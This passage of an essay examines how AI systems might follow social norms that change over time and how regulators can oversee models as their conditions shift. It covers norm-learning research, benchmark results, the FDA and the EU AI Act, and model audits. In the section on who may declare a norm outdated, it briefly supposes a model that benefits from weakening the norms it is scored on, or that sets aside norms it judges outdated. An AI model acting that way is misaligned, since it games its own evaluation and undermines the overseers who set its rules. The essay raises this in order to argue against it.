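The model assumes that at any time one set of values serves a group best, and that moving towards it is an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for harmful shifts, such as an erosion of human rights protections. If a state started to reward people for informing on their neighbours, E would move towards informing, and the user who lagged behind would be the one behaving well. An assistant that held people to their earlier values would be a safeguard, but the formula would count it as a cost.

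The model's other simplifications affect the size of the effects more than their direction. It assumes that everyone has an assistant, that all assistants and users share the same settings, and that nobody is born or dies, although societies often change their values as one generation replaces another. Nobody has measured α for a real assistant or worked out how many days a step lasts. The model can show how a trust trap could arise, but not how long one would last in practice.

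It also gives a developer no way to find E. Each proposal below replaces E with something people can observe or agree on.

### Following the norms people now have

A developer could have a system infer norms from how the people around it behave, as a new employee does, instead of giving it a fixed list of rules. Nobody needs to tell a cleaner not to break the vases, because every contract relies on unstated norms.

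Learning such norms is a smaller task than learning everything people value. Norms mostly rule actions out, so a system can follow them without knowing which outcome is best, and people still set the general direction. Children learn norms, so the task is possible.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, turned this idea into a method. Their simulated agents pick apples, clean a river and have marked territories. Each agent assumes that everyone else knows one shared set of norms N and mostly follows it, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

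P(N | actions) ∝ P(actions | N) · P(N)

When an agent walks past ripe apples on someone else's land, its behavior is evidence of a norm, because self-interest alone would have led it to take them. Suppose a newcomer starts with a 5% belief that the norm exists, and that agents leave the apples 95% of the time if it does and 20% of the time if it does not. Each agent that leaves them multiplies the odds by 4.75, so three in a row raise the newcomer's belief to 85%. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that their agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn from punishment by trial and error. The norms also survived as newcomers replaced experienced agents.

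That stability is a drawback when a norm should end. Suppose the newcomer has seen 100 people leave the apples, and the village then drops the norm, so that people take them 80% of the time. A learner that treats the norm as permanent would need roughly 80 more observations before it thought the norm had probably gone. Giving old observations less weight would shorten the delay, but a few rule-breakers could then mislead the learner. Newcomers who infer a norm also comply with it, and their compliance becomes evidence for the next newcomers, so a population of such learners could keep a norm going after it had stopped benefiting anyone.

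A system that copies existing norms also helps to preserve the harmful ones. Norms also depend on the limits of the people who follow them. Anyone may write to a member of parliament, and this works because writing a letter takes effort. A system that sent a million letters would follow the norm but defeat its purpose. To avoid that, it would have to understand what the norm is for, which brings back much of the difficulty that norm-following was supposed to remove.

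### How well agents learn unwritten norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current AI agents can work out a community's unwritten norms. An agent enters a simple simulated place, such as a café or a post office, with an errand to complete. The other agents there follow a hidden rule, such as staying out of a marked zone, walking round the room in one direction, or queuing in an odd shape. The 50 rules are arbitrary so that a model cannot recall them from its training data. Agents can always break a rule, but everyone then sees a red cross on the offender.

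The agent has 200 steps to learn. The researchers then fix its final belief about the rule and give it new errands, some in the same layout and some in an unfamiliar one. An errand counts as a success only if the agent finishes it without a violation.

| Who was tested | Success, same layout | Success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
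| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The errands were easy, and Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the familiar layout. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. The human figure uses the best result for each of 25 rules, so it shows that the tasks are solvable but not how an average person would do.

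The models were better at telling norms from habits. For eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, Li and colleagues gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit that nobody enforced. The model kept a perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the rule.

How the models learned matters more for outdated norms than their scores do. Their beliefs improved most after they had broken the rule themselves, less after they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or on both observation and their own experience. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but revised its belief only after it was penalized itself.

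An agent with that weakness would have especially great difficulty detecting that a norm has lapsed. Nobody punishes it for still obeying the old norm, so it doesn't get the kind of correction it learns from best. The main sign of the change is that other people now freely do what the norm forbade, and these models made little use of such evidence. Learning a new prohibition could therefore be easier for them than dropping an old one.

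*NormGym* does not directly test norms that go out of date, since each rule stays fixed. Every sanction is also immediate and public, while real disapproval is often late, private or disputed, which should make the task harder. But stronger models than those tested are already in use, so the scores probably understate what the best agents can do. Fine-tuning helped only modestly. The best method raised a small model's success on unfamiliar rules from 0% to 13.7%, and the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

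### Standards for social roles

Developers could also ask what people would accept as good conduct from a system in a given position, instead of copying what people do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the common practice of training AI systems to satisfy preferences, which change over time, depend on context and come out of a person's reasons and values. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

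Tying norms to roles has advantages when conditions change. A doctor's duty of confidentiality has outlasted many changes in what patients want to hide. A role also has a purpose, so people can decide whether to revise a standard by asking whether those affected would still agree to it, knowing what they know now. Different systems can have different standards, so a dispute about fairness in an electricity grid need not delay a privacy rule for personal assistants.

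Confucian thought also asks people to play their proper roles, such as ruler and minister or father and son. When European industrial powers confronted China in the nineteenth century, China failed to design new roles in time, and decades of conflict followed. Advanced AI could change work and government faster than industry did. It could also behave unlike any human being, which would make past experience with human roles a poor guide.

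Supporters can reply that, for now, AI systems mostly help people with existing jobs, which already have laws and norms that people can extend. Society would then have time to adjust its roles step by step. This reply assumes gradual change, and it is much weaker if AI takes over a large part of the economy within a few years. Even then, adding up everyone's preferences might not work better, because that would be even harder during such an upheaval.

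Setting standards by agreement is also difficult. Majority rule could let 60% of people agree on a standard that exploits the other 40%, while requiring unanimity might result in no standards at all. A workable procedure probably needs some protections that a vote cannot remove, and people would have to settle those first.

Real negotiation is also slow. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach, using shortcuts that give up some accuracy to save effort. A familiar shortcut of this kind is to ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Approximating agreement would let a system respond to a new situation before any committee had met. But the system would be acting without people's actual consent, and its estimate of what they would agree to may rest on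 how people reasoned in the past. The approach seems safer as a stopgap until the people affected can decide for themselves.

### Institutions that revise norms

Societies already have ways of changing their norms. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) proposes connecting AI systems to them. Human groups depend on shared judgements of what is acceptable, and institutions produce those judgements. Hadfield uses "institutions" broadly, to include courts, legislatures and even a conversation at work about who left the milk out.

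On this view, a written list of principles is not enough. Vague phrases in a constitution, such as "due process", can last for centuries only because courts keep deciding what they mean. A model trained on the text alone has no way to settle disputes, and a model trained on past judgements cannot tell when the judgements change. Hadfield's example is mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic, where the expected behaviour shifted quickly and for many reasons. An aligned system would need to keep checking the current norms, as people do.

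Hadfield's lab is studying agents that pay special attention to what a group punishes and to which authority its members consult when deciding whom to punish. The talk also suggests new institutions for AI, such as online services that give a system a quick and legitimate ruling on whether an action is acceptable. Juries of ordinary citizens could take part in training.

This proposal has the clearest answer to how a norm should change, which is through the procedures that a society already recognises. It also explains why revision shouldn't be too easy. People cannot plan or specialise unless they trust that what is acceptable today will be acceptable next month. Hadfield argues that successful groups have had institutions that balance this stability against the ability to adapt.

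The weak point is the quality of the institutions. A member of Hadfield's audience worried that AI could let institutions drift away from the people they serve, because rulers and companies would need fewer people to carry out their decisions. Hadfield replied that a system can align with human institutions without taking part in them as a voter, juror or judge. This distinction is useful but only partly answers the worry, because an institution could lose touch with people if AI does its routine work, even if no AI ever votes. Hadfield conceded that institutions can go wrong, citing the free-speech rights that let American corporations spend heavily on politics.

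### Different norms for different communities

A society doesn't have to change all its norms at once. In 2025 Leibo and others, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, argued that alignment should make room for communities with their own coherent norms instead of aiming at a single standard. People with deeply different values have long used conventions and institutions to live together. Variation also limits the damage from a bad change, because one community can try a new norm while others keep the old one.

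In the DeepMind model, training every assistant towards the same principles can keep groups away from the values that are best for them. Suppose the best values for two groups lie at +1 and −1, and a developer trains every assistant partly towards a fixed set of principles at 0. If the assistant gives the principles as much weight as the user's own values, with w = 0.1 and α = 0.2 as before, each group settles halfway to the centre, at +0.5 and −0.5. Unlike the delay after a shock, this distortion does not fade. Social influence can have the same effect without any assistant, so removing the common principles would not necessarily preserve the differences between the groups.

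Some practices are wrong even if a community regards them as essential, and an assistant told to respect local custom could end up helping with them. Developers could set outer limits and leave everything within them to communities, a possibility that Tomašev and colleagues also mention. Setting those limits is difficult because members of a culture cannot easily tell its vital rules from its arbitrary ones, since they learn both in the same way and punish violations of both. Most people also belong to several communities, so an assistant would often have to decide whose norms apply to a conversation.

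*ProgressGym*, a 2024 project by Qiu and colleagues, collected historical text from nine centuries and trained 18 language models on different periods. Its three tasks are to follow values as they change, predict the next change, and manage the loop in which people and AI systems influence each other's values. A system that could do this might take into account the moral blind spots of its own time.

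Historical data is useful because it contains real changes in values, including some that almost everyone now approves of. But old texts mostly record the views of people who could write, and they aren't labeled to show which changes were progress and which were decline. A forecaster who extended the trends of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries might have predicted ever wider acceptance of the Atlantic slave trade. Predicting values well is therefore not enough to justify acting on the predictions. Such forecasts could still help identify norms that should be reconsidered.

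### Who may declare a norm outdated?

Every one of these proposals can make two opposite mistakes: keeping a norm for too long, or dropping one that should have held. Let p be the probability that a norm is outdated, K the harm of keeping it if it is, and D the harm of dropping it if it is not. Dropping the norm is better only if pK is greater than (1 − p)D, which means

p > D / (K + D)

Suppose someone suggests dropping an assistant's ban on giving out home addresses, because most are easy to find anyway. If wrongly dropping the ban would do nine times as much harm as needlessly keeping it, the company should be more than 90% sure that the ban is unnecessary before dropping it. A small, reversible trial can reduce the harm from wrongly dropping a norm, which lowers the confidence required. This doesn't help much with addresses, since nobody can take back an address once a stalker has it.

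A model can detect signs that a norm is outdated because it processes more cases than any person could review, but it is poorly suited to decide whether the norm should change. If it is scored on meeting norms, it would benefit from easier ones, and if it may set aside any norm it judges outdated, none of its norms are firm. Developers can get most of the benefit by letting the model report a suspected problem while it continues to follow the norm, or pauses for guidance if following it would do serious harm. They could also use one system to suggest revisions and another to comply with the result, so that neither gains from weakening the norms.

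Users know their own circumstances but, as in the trust trap, they may be content with an assistant that is holding them back. They also cannot speak for other people a rule protects. Developers can act quickly, as OpenAI did when it removed the outdated guidance from its Model Spec, but they have a commercial interest in some revisions. Courts, legislatures and regulators change legal rules through formal procedures, which usually take longer.

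It makes sense to choose who takes part in changing a norm by asking who would suffer from a mistake. A company can reasonably decide alone that its assistant no longer needs advice written for older models. Doctors and patients should decide the hospital's limit on false alarms, because they know what an alarm now leads to. Before the company relaxes its rule on home addresses, it should consult people like the employees in the original example, who may never have used the assistant.

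## Approving and regulating models whose conditions change

A regulator approves a model on evidence about one version of it under one set of conditions. Someone measured the average error of model f on distribution P and found it within the limit. A few years later hospitals or banks may be using a newer version, f′, and the cases come from Q. Writing ℓ(f) for the error of f on a case, the change in average error has two parts:

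E_Q[ℓ(f′)] − E_P[ℓ(f)] = ( E_Q[ℓ(f′)] − E_Q[ℓ(f)] ) + ( E_Q[ℓ(f)] − E_P[ℓ(f)] )

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model, and the second is the effect of the world changing around it.

Suppose a program that reads scans had a 4% error rate when a regulator approved it under a 5% limit. The patients are now older, which would raise the approved version's error rate to 7%. The manufacturer has released an update that lowers the rate by 1.5 points to 5.5%, which is still over the limit. A regulator who looks only at results might wrongly blame the update for the failure, while one who reviews only updates would see an improvement and not the breach.

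### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices. The manufacturer of an AI device can freeze the model so that the product stays as authorised, but a frozen model cannot adapt when the patients change. The manufacturer can instead keep updating the model, but may then have to apply again for each important change.

A predetermined change control plan is a way round this choice. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe three things:

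- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- the likely effects of the changes.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device application. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes without submitting a new application for each one.

Under a plan for the scan reader, the manufacturer might retrain the model every year on recent patients, test it on other patients, and release it only if a 95% upper bound on its error rate is at most 5%. With 40 errors among 1,000 test patients, the measured rate is 4% but the bound is just over 5%, so the old version stays in use. If there were 80 errors among 2,000 patients, the measured rate would be the same but the bound would be about 4.7%, so the manufacturer would release the update.

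Whether an update is approved can depend on which patients it is tested on. Suppose the update has an error rate of 4.6% on the patients from the original application, where the old version had 4%. A plan that required every update to do at least as well on those patients would block this one, even though it is better for the patients hospitals now treat. Comparing each version only with its predecessor could let small losses accumulate. If every update may be half a point worse than the last, ten updates can raise the error rate by five points. It seems safer to hold every version to the same error limit on recent patients.

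Even a good plan deals mainly with changes to the model. It makes it easier to respond to new conditions, but someone still has to notice that conditions have changed. The FDA has separately asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use.

Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan. Of those plans, 72% contained all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol for making them, an assessment of their impact and a way of notifying users.

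Of the plans that described how users would learn of a change, 70% included revised labels or instructions and 30% included direct correspondence. A hospital with its own limit on errors could easily miss an update that the manufacturer announces only in revised instructions.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that some barriers remain unidentified. Timing may be part of the explanation, since the FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023 and issued its final guidance on such plans only in December 2024, two years into the study period. The figures don't show whether devices with plans did better than devices without them.

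### A changed model and a changed world under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medicine. Before release, the provider (the company that develops and markets the system) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. An organisation that uses the system is called a deployer.

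Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the assessment relates to an intended purpose, which covers the "context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies. Training and test data must take account of the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting where people will use the system. The instructions must give the measured accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Providers therefore have to write down at least part of P, which is missing from many published accuracy figures.

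The Act calls for a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The definition covers only changes to the system itself. If a scan reader stays the same but its error rate rises from 4% to 7% because its patients are older, no new assessment follows.

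Other duties do apply:

- The system must remain consistently accurate and robust throughout its life.
- The provider must collect and review experience from its use.
- A provider with reason to think that the system no longer conforms must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.
- The deployer must monitor the system as the instructions direct and, where relevant, inform the provider.
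- The deployer must keep the input data representative, as far as it controls them.

So the Act covers a shift in the world through duties to monitor and correct, which depend on somebody finding the problem. A provider that checks few cases will seldom have reason to think anything is wrong, and the monitoring experiments showed that even a well-designed alarm can come late. The duty about input data also has a gap, because a hospital that controls which scanner it uses still has little control over who falls ill.

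Oddly, if the provider retrains the scan reader to cope with older patients, the retraining may count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment, although the failure that made it necessary did not require one. The duty to correct faults should stop providers from leaving a failing model alone. Still, they have a good reason to describe future retraining in the first assessment, since changes planned there do not count as substantial. This works much like the FDA's plans.

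Expiry dates also catch changes in the world, after a delay. Certificates from independent assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for a separate list of high-risk uses, and can be extended only after a reassessment. The assessor must also suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider fixes the problem in time. But for most of the listed uses, including hiring and education, providers assess their own systems without a notified body, so they have no certificate that could expire or be withdrawn.

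A further clause covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, but only for systems that continue learning after release. A frozen lending model that changes who applies for loans is not covered by this clause, though the general duty of consistent performance still applies to it.

### Borderline cases

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) uses the example of a recruitment system that a provider assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. CERRE is a regulation think tank, and companies such as Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes this paper. The table lists the paper's cases and adds a recession in the last row, where the answer follows from the Act's definition.

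| What happens | What changes | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer adds staff records and video analysis, and uses the system for promotions | Model and purpose | Likely, if unplanned |
| The employer uses it for every job it advertises | Applicants | Unclear |
| The employer retrains it on the past year's applications | Model | Unclear, unless planned |
| The employer lowers the score needed for the shortlist | Settings | Unclear |
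| The vendor swaps in a newer language model | Model | Depends on what the provider planned |
| A recession brings a different mix of applicants | Applicants | No |

The cases in the second and last rows could have the same effect on the system's errors, because in both an unchanged model is used on people unlike those in its test data. The law can treat them differently because only one of them results from someone's decision. That distinction makes sense for assigning blame, but less sense for determining whether the system still works.

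CERRE also points out that the provider makes a strategic choice when it defines the scope of the first assessment. A broad scope means fewer reassessments later, but it should also mean more testing at the start. An assessor should be wary of a long list of planned changes with little evidence behind it.

A case from surgery shows how an approved improvement to one system can harm another. One program estimates each patient's risk before an operation. A second monitors patients on the ward and sounds an alarm sooner for those the first rated high-risk. The first program's provider then issues an update that makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly people. The provider's change plan includes the update, so a new assessment is unlikely.

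Suppose the ward program catches 90% of deteriorating patients when it uses the sensitive setting and 70% otherwise. If the update moves 200 elderly patients out of the high-risk class and 20 of them deteriorate, the program will miss six of them instead of two. The program's provider has changed nothing, but an improvement to someone else's model has shifted the program's inputs.

Draft European Commission guidelines may eventually help. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that they treat several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. Under that approach, the risk update would be a change to the whole chain. But the draft deals with which systems count as high-risk, and even if it were extended to modifications, it would not settle which vendor must pay for the new assessment.

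A system's actual use can also drift from its intended purpose. Under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose matches one on the list. Suppose a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and the personnel department gradually starts using it to compare job candidates. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. There may also be no earlier assessment of the assistant, which would leave no baseline for judging whether a "substantial modification" has occurred.

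These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Commission published its draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). As of June, the guidelines on substantial modification had not come out, according to CERRE. The guidelines may therefore settle some of the unclear entries in the table before anyone has to act on them.

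### Permitted conditions for driverless cars

A regulator can also approve a model only for specified conditions. For driverless cars, these conditions are called the operational design domain, and they can include road types, speeds, weather and times of day. If a car fails in one of these conditions, the regulator can withdraw permission for that condition only.

Suppose several of a company's driverless cars enter a stretch of freeway closed for repairs. The regulator could bar the cars from freeways until the company fixes the problem, but let them keep running on city streets.

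The ban could be justified even if, as the company might object, its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Closed freeways make up a tiny share of the miles driven, so a serious weakness there would barely change the average injury rate, as in the rare-case example. The weakness need not come from distribution shift, since road works are not new and the cars may never have been reliable around them.

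Limiting a model to certain conditions works only if someone can tell when those conditions end. A car can check whether it is on a freeway. It has more trouble detecting a closure that workers set up an hour ago, and a lender would find it harder still to tell whether a model approved for "a normal economy" may still be used. Narrow limits can also harm people outside them. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers on some road, keeping them off it means more injuries there, and the people injured will never know that a rule was partly responsible.

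### Audits of models that someone else runs

Many organisations now rent access to a language model instead of running their own, so the provider decides when the model changes. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and employers can rely on the result for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether an audit of a rented model stays accurate for that long.

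In the experiment, language models from five providers acted as investors. Each read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the audit three times, in September 2025, a year later, and five weeks after that, with 248,400 requests in all.

By the second audit, two of the four models in the first had been retired, and a hosting company had withdrawn another from the service that Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. It received identical prompts, but its pattern of bias had changed. Attending an elite university raised the average investment by 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 and by 0.37 in 2026. The advantage for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero.

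A joint test of nine such effects gave p = 0.005, although no single change remained significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In the repeat five weeks later, no effect differed detectably from the September result. The evidence that something changed over the year is therefore fairly good, but it is weaker for any one effect. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or only how it ran the model. The 2025 records also lack confirmation of which model answered.

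Some findings did last. Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs, whichever model made the decision. Facchini does not claim that this preference is unfair, only that it is large enough to track. But the preference could take a different form in a newer model. With DeepSeek's 2025 model, these founders were 7 percentage points more likely to get funding, and those who got it received €30,435 more than other funded founders. With its successor, the gap in funding rates rose to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to €9,403. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported a much smaller preference and missed the wider gap in funding rates.

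Providers give limited warning of such changes. The notice periods in their documents range from zero to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model, although their general policy was six. No contract that Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one version of Gemini to the next version. It announced this in a changelog, but the model's responses do not reveal the switch.

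Facchini proposes that a change of model, rather than a calendar date, should trigger a new audit, and that every response should identify the version that produced it. Auditors could also test whole families of models. The first two ideas seem clearly useful. Testing a family can show that a bias tends to persist, but the size of the effects varied too much for such a test to confirm that the current model meets a numerical limit.

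A trigger also depends on someone announcing the change, and some changes are never announced. A deployer can partly protect itself by sending the model the same test cases at regular intervals. A lasting difference in the answers, beyond ordinary variation, suggests that the model has changed. These cases cannot reveal a change in the real applicants, so the deployer also needs fresh cases with reliable labels. If results stay steady on the old cases but get worse on the fresh ones, conditions outside the model have probably changed.

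A firm can afford this. Facchini used 5,400 requests per run, enough to detect a change of about 0.10 standard deviations in the effect of education. Detecting a change half that size would take roughly four times as many requests. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids unannounced changes to the model, but its applicants can still change.

### Permission that follows the evidence

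Mukundan and colleagues, whose treatment of diabetic eye disease tied reliance on a system to the evidence for it, propose a general procedure called a validity case. An institution that wants to act on a model's output must answer these questions:

- What exactly is the claim, and what decision will it support?
- Do the data measure what the institution says they measure?
- What other explanations or missing facts could undermine the claim?
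- Why does the evidence apply to these people and this setting?
- How much reliance does the evidence justify?
- Who must answer a challenge from someone affected?
- Which changes require a new validation, and who can suspend use?

The answer to the last question should cover both a new model and a new population or way of working, which is the main difference from the AI Act's definition of substantial modification. Under a validity case, the scan reader's older patients would be a reason to reassess it even though the program had not changed.

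The assessor's finding determines what the institution may do.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it |
| The claim makes sense, but the evidence is too weak | Gather more, narrow the use, or do not rely on the claim |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, and monitor it |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption has failed | Suspend use, investigate, and reconsider past decisions |

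A distribution shift can lead to the situation in the last row. The duty to review past decisions is valuable there because a lender may have rejected good applicants for months before anyone noticed the shift, and repairing the model does not help those applicants.

Mukundan and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they will leave within a year. The model predicted well among people the firm had hired, and managers read a low score as a lack of diligence. The assessor would make the firm withdraw the claim about diligence, since people also leave because of poor conditions or better offers. The firm could not reject applicants automatically until it had evidence about applicants in general, because its data cover only people it hired. Any approval would specify the type of job, the population, the outcome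 and the model's role in the decision.

It would also require the firm to watch for changes in recruitment and working conditions. If the firm raised pay or let people work from home, its staff would stay or leave for different reasons. A correct prediction rule could then become wrong without any change in who applied, which would be a concept shift.

The conditions of an approval can include the people who work with the model. If AI-assisted doctors do better in a trial, the result is evidence about that combination of model, doctors and procedures. If a hospital later removes the specialist who corrected the model's mistakes, the evidence no longer applies, but a statistical monitor on the model's inputs would not detect the change because the model and the patients are the same.

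The proposal is demanding, and nobody has yet shown that it works in practice. Mukundan and colleagues set no universal standard of accuracy and admit that a completed template proves nothing by itself. Assessors would need expertise, independence and access to the evidence, and two assessors could reach different conclusions. The proposal also suits a hiring tool better than a general assistant. No one can confidently specify what users will ask a general assistant next, so its average performance in test conversations doesn't guarantee how it will perform in use. The proposal would allow narrower claims based on chosen scenarios, or restrict the assistant to a defined task.

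### Comparing the regulator's options

These regimes use five basic tools, alone or together.

| Tool | Main cost | What it misses | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permitted conditions | Some useful applications stay off limits | Rare failures inside the limits, and changes that nobody can observe at the time | People who would have benefited from wider use |
| Expiry dates | Repeated assessments, even if nothing has changed | Sudden changes between assessments | People affected before the next assessment |
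| Planned changes | More work before approval | Changes in the world that nobody responds to | People affected by a bad update |
| Continuous monitoring | Labels and staff for as long as the model is in use | Small failures, and harm before the alarm | People affected before the alarm |
| Rules stated by purpose | Disputes over what the rule requires | Breaches that are hard to prove | Companies that misjudge the rule, and people harmed while the dispute goes on |

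The right expiry date depends on how fast conditions change. If rare requests grow slowly, as in the earlier retraining example, the assistant stays within its 1% limit for about 15 months, so a yearly reassessment would come in time. A four-year certificate, the longest the AI Act allows for listed uses, would leave the assistant over the limit for almost three years, and its violation rate would reach about 2.3%.

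Expiry dates do little to protect against a sudden change. If the change is equally likely at any time, it comes on average six months before the next assessment when assessments are yearly, and two years before when they are every four years. Monitoring is worth paying for in this case, and a rule that puts the burden of proof on the company is also useful. The AI Act has a version of this rule, under which an authority can ask a provider to demonstrate that its system conforms.

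The tools also burden different people. Narrow conditions reduce the company's sales from the first day, so it will press for wider ones and has a reason to gather the evidence. A long certificate without monitoring costs the company almost nothing and leaves the risk with patients or applicants, who usually don't know that the evidence is old. Narrow conditions seem justified for a program that recommends insulin doses, while monitoring and a quick remedy are probably enough for one that suggests music.

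Most of these tools test only whether a model still meets its norm, so an outdated norm can remain in place. The exception is a rule stated in terms of its purpose, such as the AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The hospital's 5% limit on false alarms could stop being appropriate once a harmless scan replaces the biopsy. But a provider that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards can presume that it meets the requirements they cover. If a standard contains a number, that number can become outdated even though the Act still requires "appropriate" accuracy. An assessor renewing a certificate should therefore check whether the limit is still right as well as whether the model meets it.

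### The case for fixed rules

There is a reasonable case for a fixed limit, because flexible standards make it harder to predict what the law will require. A lender about to spend millions on a model can plan for a limit of three percentage points on a gap in approval rates. If the standard is instead "a fair gap in the circumstances", the lender can't be sure what the finished model will have to satisfy, and it may respond by building nothing, or by hiring lawyers instead of collecting better data.

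Fixed rules also treat companies alike. If each approval comes with its own conditions, two lenders with the same model can face different limits because one negotiated better, and small firms are likely to fare worst. Whenever a regulator reviews a limit, the companies it binds also have a strong reason to argue their case, while each rejected applicant has little to gain from doing the same. Lobbyists have fewer opportunities to influence a limit that only a legislature can change.

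The argument about lobbying is perhaps the best of the three, but it has limits. Legislatures change their minds too, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for the listed uses by 16 months before they had applied. And a rule that appears to treat groups equally can become misleading over time, as the hospital's rule of equal rates of follow-up scans did once illness had doubled in one group.

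A law can keep much of the certainty by fixing a formula and letting the number follow from it. Let p be a patient's chance of having cancer, B the benefit of an alarm if the patient has it, and H the harm of an alarm if not. The rule could be to raise an alarm whenever

p ≥ H / (B + H)

With B at 9 and H at 1, the threshold is 10%. If the scan that replaces the biopsy cuts H to 0.1, the threshold drops to about 1%, and every manufacturer can calculate the new threshold on the day the hospitals switch. Lobbyists would then argue about the values of B and H, but those are at least narrow questions that doctors and patients know more about than the companies do.
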